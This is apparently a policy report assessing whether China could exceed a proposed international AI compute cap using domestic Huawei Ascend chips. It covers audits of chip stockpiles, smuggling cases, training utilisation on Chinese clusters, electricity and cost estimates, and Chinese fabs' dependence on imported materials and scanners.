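The inspections in MIRI's draft agreement would cover new production, but inspectors would also need to know what each member already had in storage. Members could declare their loose dies and stacks on joining, and auditors could check the declarations with a simple balance:

parts in storage = parts made or bought − parts in accelerators − parts scrapped

Auditors could check the quantity of imported parts bought against foreign suppliers' records. In the Sophgo case, TSMC could tell from its records how many dies it had made to the design, but the customer listed was wrong. TSMC learned who had the dies only after someone found one in a Huawei product. CSIS describes the US foundry rule of January 2025 as a white list of approved chip designers, and warns that a company on the list could still be tempted to order chips for Huawei.

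Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, and Faraday, a chip design services company, supplied restricted memory by attaching it to cheap processors. Part of their evidence is that CoAsia's revenue rose sharply just after the controls began. They believe this trade has stopped, since revenue returned to normal after they exposed it. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is speculative because it relies on the two companies' monthly filings, which can reveal unusual sales but not how many parts changed hands.

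Foreign suppliers also lose track of goods once they are inside China. CSIS's sources say two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought American equipment after promising to use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm and denying any connection with Huawei. In early 2025 they completed a sale of unused machines to SMIC for its 7 nm plant. Even legitimate suppliers may not report such transfers. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* describes how the Shanghai branch of a German engineering company arranged for Chinese suppliers to deliver 884 controlled items to SMIC in 2021 and 2022. The company later reported the violations and said it had not realised deliveries within China needed a US licence.

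Audits can also come too late. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over alleged illegal shipments of about $126 million of equipment to SMIC, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The last of those shipments was in July 2022, more than three years earlier. In that time, a state could have assembled and used all its stored dies and memory.

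Scrap is the easiest part of the balance to falsify. If a state assembled 1.45 million 910Cs and 20 percent failed, it could declare a 25 percent failure rate and hide 72,500 working accelerators, or about 57,000 H100-equivalents. The false figure would look reasonable, since CSIS's sources put the failure rate at about 25 percent and Epoch AI assumes 20. Inspectors could insist on seeing the failed packages and test a sample, but the state could claim that it had already discarded those from before the agreement.

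No foreign records would exist for dies and memory made in China, so inspectors would need several years of production records from SMIC, CXMT and the packaging plants. An agreement could reduce this burden by setting a deadline for members to package their loose parts, place them under seal or destroy them. A state could still hide some parts, but to use them it would need packaging equipment and a data centre that inspectors did not know about.

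## Whether many weaker chips can train a frontier model

A state with enough dies and memory for a million accelerators would still have to make the accelerators work together on one model. Their combined peak speed overstates what they can do, because chips in a training run spend much of their time exchanging data, waiting for each other and recovering from failures. Chinese developers have trained large models on clusters of Chinese-designed chips, but with far less compute than a frontier run probably needs in 2026.

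### Why peak speeds don't add up

A frontier model is too large for one chip. With a common training method, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, because the chips store recent adjustments to the parameter as well as its value. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, therefore needs about 26 terabytes, or all the memory of 200 Ascend 910Cs. Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work:

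- Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications across chips, which must combine their partial results many times in each training step.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers, and each group passes its results to the next.
- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens have to travel between chips.
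- Data parallelism runs copies of the model on different text. The copies combine their corrections at the end of each step.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into training the model:

utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

The active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Each takes about two operations to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change, which gives the 6. Chips often repeat some calculations to save memory, but this measure doesn't count the repeats. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21 percent for a model trained on Nvidia's B300s, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts.

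Suppose 10,000 chips run at 40 percent utilisation and so do the work of 4,000 chips at full speed. If doubling the cluster lowers utilisation to 30 percent, 20,000 chips do the work of 6,000, only 1.5 times as much as before. A state whose chips are half as fast would need more of them to do the same work, and the larger cluster would also lower utilisation. At 30 percent utilisation, it would need 4,000 / (0.5 × 0.3), or about 26,700 chips, to match the original cluster.

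A cluster with more chips also has more frequent failures. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 has a failure about every 53 minutes. One failure can stop the whole run, because the other chips need the missing results to continue. The developers then have to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro on CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 linked Ascend 910C chips. With a publicly available training recipe, utilisation was only 11.67 percent, and communication took up 52 percent of the chips' running time. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 25 percentage points of this, pipeline parallelism for 19 and expert parallelism for 8.

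Removing all the communication would at best have doubled utilisation, to about 24 percent, so the calculations were also slow. Ordinary matrix multiplications kept the chips' matrix circuits over 90 percent busy. But when running V4-Pro's mechanism for picking out the relevant parts of a long text, the chips spent most of their time fetching scattered data. The institute raised utilisation to 34.22 percent by dividing the model differently, overlapping communication with arithmetic and rewriting the slowest routines.

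### Huawei's larger networks

Chip companies link a limited number of chips with a very fast network and connect these groups with a slower one. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for how fast each chip can send data.

| System | Chips in the fast network | Link speed per chip | Full speed for all chips at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | yes |
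| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | no |

CloudMatrix's links are slower than Nvidia's but fast enough for its 910C chips. A 910C can perform about 1,950 16-bit operations for every byte it can send, and Nvidia's B300 about 2,500, so the 910C has over a quarter more link speed relative to its computing speed. Each 910C can also reach 383 other chips at its full link speed. On a Blackwell system, traffic that leaves the 72-chip rack slows to 0.1 terabytes a second, a ninth of the speed inside.

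This takes a lot of extra hardware. Patel and colleagues count 14 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, for each chip, or about 5,400 per CloudMatrix. They describe the network as entirely optical, but Epoch AI says the links within each rack are copper, which would mean fewer transceivers. Either way, the system has many more parts that can fail than a 72-chip rack.

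Huawei can't connect every pair of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD's 8,192 chips at full speed, so it uses a layered network. The network connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. A chip can therefore send data into the network at the 1 terabyte a second listed in the table, but the data may arrive more slowly.

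Even a little traffic between distant chips can slow communication substantially. If a tenth of a job's data has to cross links that give each chip a tenth of the local speed, and the transfers happen one after another, communication takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 times as long as it would if all the data stayed local. These figures are illustrative because Huawei hasn't published how much data can cross the SuperPoD at once. The 1,024-chip version it showed in July 2026 was the size of a single pod, so it would not have needed the top layer of switches.

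Developers can limit the communication slowdown by keeping tensor parallelism, which requires chips to exchange data constantly, within a rack and running one copy of the model in each pod. The pods then only have to combine their gradients once per step. This works best for models that fit comfortably in a pod.

Epoch AI thinks mixture-of-experts models could also suit the SuperPoD. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip fewer to hold, which helps when the chips are weak. The chips exchange many messages, but Huawei says 96 percent of them are only two bytes, so the number of messages a chip can handle per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. The *SLAI T-Rex* measurements are consistent with this, since expert traffic took far less time than the other kinds, but they come from CloudMatrix, which has no layers.

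Developers can also change the model to suit the network. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a Huawei paper, describes Ascend chips as having high computing power relative to their link speed and memory bandwidth. Huawei simulated different model shapes and found that models with wider layers made better use of the chips. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data that chips exchange. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, rearranged its LongCat-Flash model so that chips could do more arithmetic while data travelled to and from the model's experts.

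### CANN and the failed R2 run

CANN is Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei first released it in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. Such a lag can make chips much slower, because software alone can change a chip's output several times over. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

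The best-known failure to train a model on Ascend chips is DeepSeek's R2. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI presents this as evidence that CANN is immature, though without technical details, faulty chips or network problems are hard to rule out.

Other teams have since got much better results from tuning. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's system improvements raised utilisation by 35 percent relative to the starting point. The Shenzhen institute nearly tripled its own utilisation. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could improve CANN by running demanding models on it and showing Huawei where the software is slow, as American developers have done for CUDA. A breakout would speed this up, because developers who now prefer Nvidia would have to use Ascend. But some of the work is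 specific to one model, so the attention routines that the Shenzhen institute rewrote for V4-Pro might not help with the next design.

### What Chinese developers have trained

Huawei trained two large models of its own on Ascend chips in 2025. Pangu Ultra has 135 billion parameters, and Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips. By the formula above, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters, and Huawei reported 30 percent utilisation when training it on about 6,000 chips.

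Meituan's LongCat-2.0, from mid-2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan reports in its model description, *LongCat-2.0*, that about 48 billion of them are active and that it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The company says it did all the training on "AI ASIC superpods", which use chips designed specifically for AI, and never had to return to an earlier copy of the model because training had gone wrong.

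| Model | Chips | Training | Operations | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascends | from scratch | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | – |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascends | from scratch | – | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 910Cs, probably about 1,000 | further training only | – | 34% |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 50,000 Chinese chips | from scratch | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | – |

The chip count for V4-Pro comes from *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), which reports a Shenzhen government statement that probably describes the same project.

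Utilisation of 30 to 34 percent is respectable, though below the 38 to 43 percent Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia H100s in 2024. The Beam model reached 21 percent on B300s. Slower chips are easier to keep busy because the network has more time to deliver the data for each calculation. At these rates, a 910C does about 270 trillion useful operations a second and a B300 about 470 trillion, so the B300 is 1.8 times as fast in practice, compared with 2.9 times on paper. The comparison is rough because the models and the kinds of training differ.

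It is uncertain who made LongCat-2.0's chips. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX confirmed that their hardware supports the model, but that only means their chips can run it. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that outsiders identified the chip as the 910C from clues such as 64 gigabytes of memory per die. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion-parameter models onto Chinese chips* describes superpods of up to 48 machines, which also fits the 910C, because at eight chips per machine the largest would hold 384 chips, the same number as a CloudMatrix.

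Meituan's chip count is less certain than headlines suggest. xyzlabs writes that the company never officially gave a total, but The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes it describing a "50,000-chip domestic compute cluster". i-SCOOP says each chip has less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. A whole 910C has 128 gigabytes across two dies, so Meituan may be counting each die as a chip, in which case the cluster had only 25,000 910Cs.

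Meituan's figure of "millions of accelerator-hours" is plausible for a run of this size. At 30 percent utilisation, the run would take about 12 million chip-hours on 910Cs, or ten days on 50,000 of them. i-SCOOP gives the figure in "accelerator-days", which is less plausible because even two million days would imply utilisation below 8 percent.

If LongCat-2.0 was trained on 910Cs, it is good evidence for Chinese chip design, networks and software, but weaker evidence for Chinese manufacturing, because many 910Cs contain TSMC dies and Korean memory. A state relying on its own factories would mostly have 950s, and no developer has yet reported training a model of this size on them.

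The model seems to be good. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that it scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on two software engineering tests, but lower than Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. According to i-SCOOP, it trailed Gemini and Claude on more general tests, and its results had little independent confirmation at release.

### The distance to a 2026 frontier run

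LongCat-2.0 used about half as much compute as GPT-4, by the leaked estimate. If frontier training compute has grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, a run in early 2026 would need about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 180 times as many as LongCat-2.0. American developers no longer publish their training compute, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Nobody has publicly reported a run near that size on Chinese chips.

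Meituan's cluster could have done more than this one run. In three months at 30 percent utilisation, 50,000 910Cs would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth of the projected frontier run. Completing the full run in that time would take far more chips, and low utilisation would greatly increase the number. The rough estimate of 670,000 H100-equivalents for a three-month run assumes about 35 percent utilisation. At 20 percent, a state would need about 1.2 million. At the 11.67 percent that the Shenzhen institute started with, it would need 2 million, more than twice Huawei's expected production for 2026.

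Failures would also be much more frequent. Providing 670,000 H100-equivalents would take about 1.3 million Ascend 950s, compared with about 170,000 of the chips Nvidia is selling in 2026. If every chip failed once in five years, the Nvidia cluster would have a failure every 15 minutes and the Ascend cluster every two minutes. Restarting the whole run each time would be impossible, so developers would need software that could drop failed chips and continue with the rest. The run would also span at least 160 full-size SuperPoDs, with slower links between them than inside them.

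None of this rules out a frontier run on Ascend chips, but the largest known runs don't show that one would work. China can already use these chips to exceed a strict compute cap, however. Training LongCat-2.0 took ten times as many operations as MIRI's draft agreement would allow.

### Running models and reinforcement learning

Inference, or running a finished model, is much easier to spread over weak chips than training. At one byte per parameter, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of 12 Ascend 950DTs, not counting the space for users' conversations. Each group of 12 can serve its own users without exchanging data with the others, and a failed chip interrupts only one group.

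DeepSeek's plans reflect this difference. It wants to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?* It intends to run its models on them but still trains on Nvidia chips, even though Huawei designed the 950DT for training too. The order would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, twice the compute of 50,000 910Cs. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* adds that memory shortages could limit Huawei to the low hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026 and that filling the order could take more than a year.

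Reinforcement learning involves both running a model and training it. Some chips run the model to generate attempts at tasks, which a program or another model scores. Other chips use the scores to adjust the model's parameters, then send back the new version. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute, and a state can divide that work among many separate groups of chips.

Writing attempts and adjusting parameters still have to keep pace with each other. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that training speed in this kind of work depends on the supply of finished attempts as well as on utilisation. Suppose each round takes 30,000 chip-hours of writing attempts and 10,000 of adjusting parameters, and a developer has 4,000 chips. With 3,000 chips writing and 1,000 adjusting, both parts take ten hours. If the chips are split evenly, writing takes 15 hours, and the chips that adjust parameters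 sit idle for ten of them.

The links between the chips that write and the chips that train can be fairly slow. Sending a new 1.6-terabyte version of the model over a single 200-gigabit link takes about a minute, and a developer can use many links at once. A state could therefore spread the writing over several data centres or different types of chip. The supply of HBM would still limit how fast those chips could write.

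Chinese developers have published less about reinforcement learning on domestic chips. The Shenzhen institute trained V4-Pro on prepared text and worked examples, without reinforcement learning. Meituan's training of LongCat-2.0 was closer to it. i-SCOOP reports that Meituan trained three specialist models, then had the final model learn from them through feedback on its own answers. Meituan says it did the full training run on domestic chips, which would include generating those answers.

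DeepSeek could similarly use its planned 950DTs to generate a model's attempts at tasks, and Nvidia chips to update its parameters. A compute cap that limited training clusters but not inference chips would therefore let a country keep most of the hardware it needed for reinforcement learning.

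## What the route costs in electricity and money

Weaker chips use more electricity for the same work, and low yields make each chip more expensive. Optimists argue that a determined state could simply use more electricity and spend more money. One way to test this is to estimate how much of each it would need to build and run a million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

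### Power per operation

Chips need processors, switches and optical links around them, so the fairest comparison is between whole systems. For the leading systems of 2025, the table gives SemiAnalysis's figures, as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. For 2026, it uses Huawei's specifications for one 64-chip cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD and those in *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) for Nvidia's newest rack. Speeds are in quadrillions of operations a second. Nvidia's 8-bit speeds and Rubin's 16-bit speed are calculated from the ratios between chip generations.

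| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Atlas 950 cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 | 72 | 64 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 180–220 kW | about 100 kW |
| 16-bit speed | 180 | 300 | 288 | 31.1 |
| 8-bit speed | 360 | – | 1,260 | 58.8 |
| Watts per trillion 16-bit operations a second | 0.81 | 1.87 | 0.6–0.8 | 3.2 |
| Watts per trillion 8-bit operations a second | 0.40 | – | 0.14–0.17 | 1.7 |
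| **Power for a million H100-equivalents** | 0.8 GW | 1.8 GW | 0.3 GW | 3.4 GW |

In 2025, Huawei's system used 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues give a ratio of 2.5 on their own page, so they may have revised one of the power figures.

The gap in power efficiency is much wider between the 2026 systems. The Atlas 950 uses four to five times as much power per 16-bit operation as Vera Rubin, and 10 to 12 times as much per 8-bit operation. This is partly because Nvidia moved to a 3 nm process and doubled the width of its circuits for short numbers. The 950DT is also over a third slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic, yet each chip accounts for about the same amount of system power, roughly 1,500 watts.

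Huawei's figure of 100 kilowatts is approximate and leaves out the switches between cabinets. The power penalty is smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as generating text. The Atlas 950 uses about 390 watts per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, roughly three times as much as Vera Rubin.

A state with few chips and plenty of power would have reason to run its chips as fast as possible, even if that wasted electricity. Chu and colleagues write that Rubin's highest power setting makes a rack draw 20 percent more electricity for a much smaller gain in speed. Several American companies instead run their chips below full power to save electricity.

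### National electricity supply

A million H100-equivalents would take about 33,700 Atlas 950 cabinets, containing 2.15 million chips. If switches, cooling and electrical losses added a quarter to the 3.4 gigawatts, the total would be about 4.2 gigawatts.

That is tiny compared with the generating capacity China adds each year. WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) reports that capacity grew 10.9 percent in the year to October 2026, which works out to about 410 gigawatts. The growth rate in Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026) implies that China added about 540 gigawatts in 2025.

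Much of this is solar and wind power, which a data centre cannot rely on all day. But China also opened 78 gigawatts of coal plants in 2025, according to The Business Times' *China sees record coal plant bids even as usage declines*. That is nearly 19 times what the million H100-equivalents would need. China's coal plants ran at only 48 percent of capacity that year, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in MarineLink's *China's Appetite for Coal Wanes*.

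China has spare generating capacity even at peak demand. Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* gives a record peak load of 1,551 gigawatts in July 2026. Excluding solar and wind, China had about 2,090 gigawatts of capacity, roughly 540 more than that peak. Some of those plants would be under repair or short of water, but the margin is more than a hundred times what the chips would need.

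Running the chips at full power for a year would use about 37 terawatt-hours. China used 10,368 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), so the chips would add about 0.4 percent. An energy official quoted in Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026) expects consumption to grow by 600 terawatt-hours a year until 2030. The chips would use the equivalent of about 6 percent of one year's growth.

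Electricity would become a national problem only with far more chips. With 60,000 wafers a month and a 58 percent yield, SMIC could make logic dies for about 12 million H100-equivalents a year. Providing that much compute with Atlas 950s would take about 50 gigawatts, more than the 38 gigawatts that Wood Mackenzie estimates for all of China's data centres in 2024.

### Power at the data centre

China generates enough electricity for its data centres, but it also has to deliver that power where it is needed. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that power supply isn't even a question for data centres in China. Experts at a forum covered in Caixin's *China's AI Boom Puts New Strains on the Grid, Experts Say* (2026) were less worried about total consumption than about delivering power in real time and keeping local grids stable. Wood Mackenzie expects much of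 the new demand to be in crowded cities, far from the solar and wind farms of the north and west.

Construction could also slow a surge. Wood Mackenzie expects Chinese data-centre capacity to reach 78 gigawatts by 2030, an average increase of nearly 7 gigawatts a year. Housing a million more H100-equivalents would use more than seven months of that growth. To move faster, a government could clear out commercial data centres that already have a grid connection.

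Some existing buildings couldn't house Atlas 950 cabinets, because each one weighs 1.7 tonnes and needs liquid cooling. When Nvidia introduced racks that drew over 100 kilowatts, many data centres couldn't cool them, so the company also sold a version that spread the same chips over two racks. CloudMatrix is easier to house because it averages 35 kilowatts per rack.

China is better placed than the United States to build new sites quickly. *Why China Delivers Large Transformers for AIDC Faster Than the U.S.?* cites average waits of about 120 weeks for American transformers in 2024 and argues that Chinese factories deliver sooner. This is the argument of one blogger, Liao, but it is consistent with Bloomberg reporting, relayed by Tom's Hardware, that nearly half of the data centres planned in the United States for 2026 face delay or cancellation. This is partly due to a shortage of electrical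 equipment, some of which comes from China.

Delay usually costs more than expensive power. In a Carnegie Endowment model described by Phillips-Robins, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner an estimated $500 million or more. It would be worth paying at least double the usual electricity price to avoid that delay. A state trying to use its chips before other countries could respond would have even more reason to pay extra to avoid delay.

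Under a compute cap, inefficient chips would also be easier to find. Inspectors looking for 10,000 H100-equivalents expect a site that draws about 10 megawatts. The same compute from Atlas 950s would draw about 42 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site using Atlas 950s could hold only about 2,400 H100-equivalents.

### The cost of a working die

The cost of a logic die depends on the price of a wafer and how many of its dies work:

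cost per working die = wafer price / (dies per wafer × yield)

Three people close to Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. Experts cited by Asia Times put SMIC's 7 nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's. With a 45 percent higher wafer price and a third of the yield, each working die would cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC.

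Huawei's purchases through Sophgo imply that a TSMC 7 nm wafer costs about $8,300, so SMIC would charge roughly $12,000 for a comparable one. A TSMC 5 nm wafer costs about $16,000 by common estimates, so SMIC's equivalent would cost up to $24,000. SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, a process between 7 nm and 5 nm. About 143 of the chip's 400-square-millimetre dies fit on a wafer, and the table shows the cost of each die.

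| Wafer price | 15% yield | 35% yield | 58% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $560 | $240 | $145 |
| $24,000 | $1,120 | $480 | $290 |

The 15 percent yield is a pessimistic case. A consultant quoted in LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* estimates that yields for three Huawei chips range from 25 to 46 percent on a 7 nm-class process and from 15 to 36 percent on a 5 nm-class one.

SMIC's prices may not cover its costs. Engineers quoted by Asia Times said making 5 nm chips could cost several times as much without EUV as with it. But even if a wafer cost $50,000, a die would cost only about $1,000 at a 35 percent yield.

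### The bill for a million H100-equivalents

Each 950DT also needs memory and packaging. Epoch AI assumes HBM costs $15 per gigabyte, or $1,440 for the 96-gigabyte version. Assembly might cost another $500, though this is a guess. If a fifth of packages fail, Huawei would have to assemble 2.7 million to get 2.15 million working chips. The logic dies would cost $2.6 billion at $24,000 per wafer and a 35 percent yield. The memory would cost $3.9 billion and the assembly $1.3 billion.

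The table compares this total with less favourable assumptions and with market prices.

| Basis for the estimate | Cost of a million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 35% logic yield | $8 billion |
| Manufacturing, 15% logic yield | $11 billion |
| Manufacturing, 35% logic yield, HBM at smugglers' prices | $47 billion |
| Huawei's expected AI chip revenue in 2026 | $14 billion |
| 950DTs at $20,000 each (Epoch AI's assumption) | $43 billion |
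| 950DTs at $37,000 each (September 2026) | $80 billion |
| Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each | $18 billion |

The revenue estimate is the $12 billion that Huawei expects, according to Tom's Hardware, divided by Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents. It is low partly because Huawei made the forecast before the price rises and sells many 950PRs, which are cheaper.

A private buyer would pay two to four times as much for this computing power from Huawei as from Nvidia. But much of the gap between an $8 billion manufacturing cost and an $80 billion price comes from profit and scarcity, and a government that controlled the industry could order Huawei to deliver at cost. The state would still have to pay the high price of any memory it bought from smugglers.

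Buildings could cost more than the chips. Housing computing equipment in the United States commonly costs about $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, buildings, wiring and cooling for the Atlas 950s would cost $34 billion, compared with about $3 billion for Vera Rubin racks with the same total speed. China builds more cheaply, but most of the extra cost of using its less efficient chips would still come from construction. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $3 billion a year.

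Chips and buildings would therefore total about $42 billion with chips at manufacturing cost, or $114 billion at September prices, plus servers and networks. The third phase of China's national chip fund, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), though it is meant for investing in companies over many years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were together expected to spend more than $650 billion in 2026, an average of over $160 billion each. China's government could afford what one of these companies spends in a year, particularly in an emergency.

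A surge would therefore be expensive, but the expense wouldn't prevent it. It could be stopped at a particular site if the grid connection or cooling wasn't ready, but China generates more than enough electricity to run all the chips it could soon make.

### Failed dies when wafers are scarce

A subsidy can cover the cost of failed dies, but it can't replace the wafers and machine time they used. The table shows both losses for a million H100-equivalents, assuming SMIC uses all 20,000 of its advanced wafers a month for the Ascend 950.

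| Logic yield | Cost of logic dies | Wafers | Months of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | $1.6 billion | 65,000 | 3 |
| 35% | $2.6 billion | 108,000 | 5 |
| 15% | $6.0 billion | 251,000 | 13 |

If yield fell from 35 to 15 percent, the surge would cost $3.4 billion more, which a government could easily absorb. It would also take about seven months longer, which could ruin the plan, and use another 143,000 wafers, enough for over 45 million phone processors.

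How much those months matter depends on the memory supply. The 950DTs would need about 258 million gigabytes of HBM, or at least 516,000 HBM wafers. CXMT would take at least 17 months to make them at 30,000 a month, the rate SemiAnalysis forecast for the end of 2026. SMIC would finish the logic dies sooner even at a 15 percent yield, so its defective dies would add to the cost without delaying the chips, but defective HBM from CXMT would delay them.

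Failed logic dies matter much more for a chip like the 950PR, whose memory is easier to make, because each failure reduces how many chips the state can build that year. A government could prepare by paying for factories that stand partly idle until needed, but only while it can still get the machines to equip them.

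## Whether the factories could run and grow without imports

A government can pay for spare factories in advance, but if it breaks an agreement, it should expect foreign suppliers to stop serving them. The effects would come in stages, because factories use up chemicals every day and wear out parts over months, but need new machines only to expand.

### Chemicals and gases

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that factories spread on a wafer before each exposure, would probably run short first. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts Chinese suppliers' share of the resist for immersion scanners at under 1 percent. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) gives the same figure for DUV resists in general. The forecast also warns that even Chinese-built scanners would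 remain vulnerable to export controls if they depended on Japanese resist.

A factory needs little photoresist. If it processed 20,000 wafers a month with 60 layers each, and used about 2 millilitres per layer, it would need 2,400 litres a month, and a year's supply would fit in one shipping container. But photoresist usually keeps for only six months to a year, even in cold storage, so a state can't build up several years' worth. Chinese chipmakers don't publish how much they hold, so outsiders can only guess when their lines would stop.

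Gases are less of a worry, because the gas in a DUV laser is mostly neon, which China produces and exports. Patel and colleagues also listed masks, and the blank plates used to make them, among the supplies that other countries could cut off. A factory that kept making one Ascend design could reuse its masks for a long time, but a new design would need new ones.

### Spare parts and service

ASML's engineers help maintain its scanners in China, and some parts wear out quickly. A typical DUV laser fires about 6,000 pulses a second, or 95 billion a year if it runs half the time. If its discharge chamber lasts 60 billion pulses, the factory has to replace it after about eight months. Factories can store spare chambers, but scanners also have sensors and moving stages that drift out of alignment.

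IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) claims that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source. The timing is plausible, but no production line that uses multipatterning is publicly known to have been completely cut off.

Large dies would lose the largest share of their yield. If poor maintenance doubled the defect density from 0.26 to 0.52 per square centimetre, the yield of a small phone chip would fall from 70 to 49 percent, and that of an Ascend 950 die from 35 to 12 percent. Each wafer would then provide 18 working Ascend dies instead of 50.

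Two Chinese memory makers have lost American service. In 2018 US toolmakers withdrew their engineers from Fujian Jinhua, which was starting up its first factory, and the company halted production within months. In 2022 they withdrew engineers from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, but YMTC kept its existing lines running and later expanded. This suggests keeping a mature line going is much easier than starting a new one. However, neither company lost all its foreign suppliers, so running factories in a breakout would be harder.

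### The scanners already in China

Estimates of China's stock of scanners differ partly because they count different machines. ASML's China head said in 2023 that almost 1,400 ASML machines were installed in China, according to TMTPost (2023), but that total includes measuring tools. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 DUV machines, apparently immersion scanners, imported between 2021 and 2024.

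About half of those 180 probably arrived in 2024. A US House committee found that ASML sold 70 percent of its immersion systems to China that year, up from 26 percent in 2022 (Taipei Times, 2025). ASML shipped about 130 worldwide, so China would have received about 90. Chinese buyers had been stocking up since at least 2023, with imports surging just before Dutch export limits took effect at the start of 2024 (Hsiao, *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*).

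Nobody has published a full count for 2025 and 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites Dutch reporting that Chinese companies bought over $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are now probably running in China. Immersion scanners cost about $80 million each, so $13 billion would buy at most 160. That is about 70 more than arrived in 2024, which would bring China's imports since 2021 to up to 250.

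The most relevant scanners are those in ASML's NXT:1980 series, which China could still import in 2026. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC used the original 1980i to expand its 7 nm process to over 100,000 wafers a month at very high yields.

Making advanced chips requires only a small part of this stock. The table uses Patel and colleagues' conservative assumptions of 60 layers per wafer and 165 layers an hour per scanner. The last column assumes each scanner is out of use a third of the time.

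| 7 nm-class wafers a month | Scanners, running without a break | Scanners, a third of the time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 15 |
| 60,000 | 30 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 75 |

Even with 75 layers per wafer, making 100,000 wafers a month would take fewer than 100 scanners. In an emergency, a government could move scanners from other factories to the advanced lines or strip them for spare parts. The AI Futures Project argues that China can't expand 7 nm production without either imports or better domestic scanners, but that is true only if other factories keep the scanners they have.

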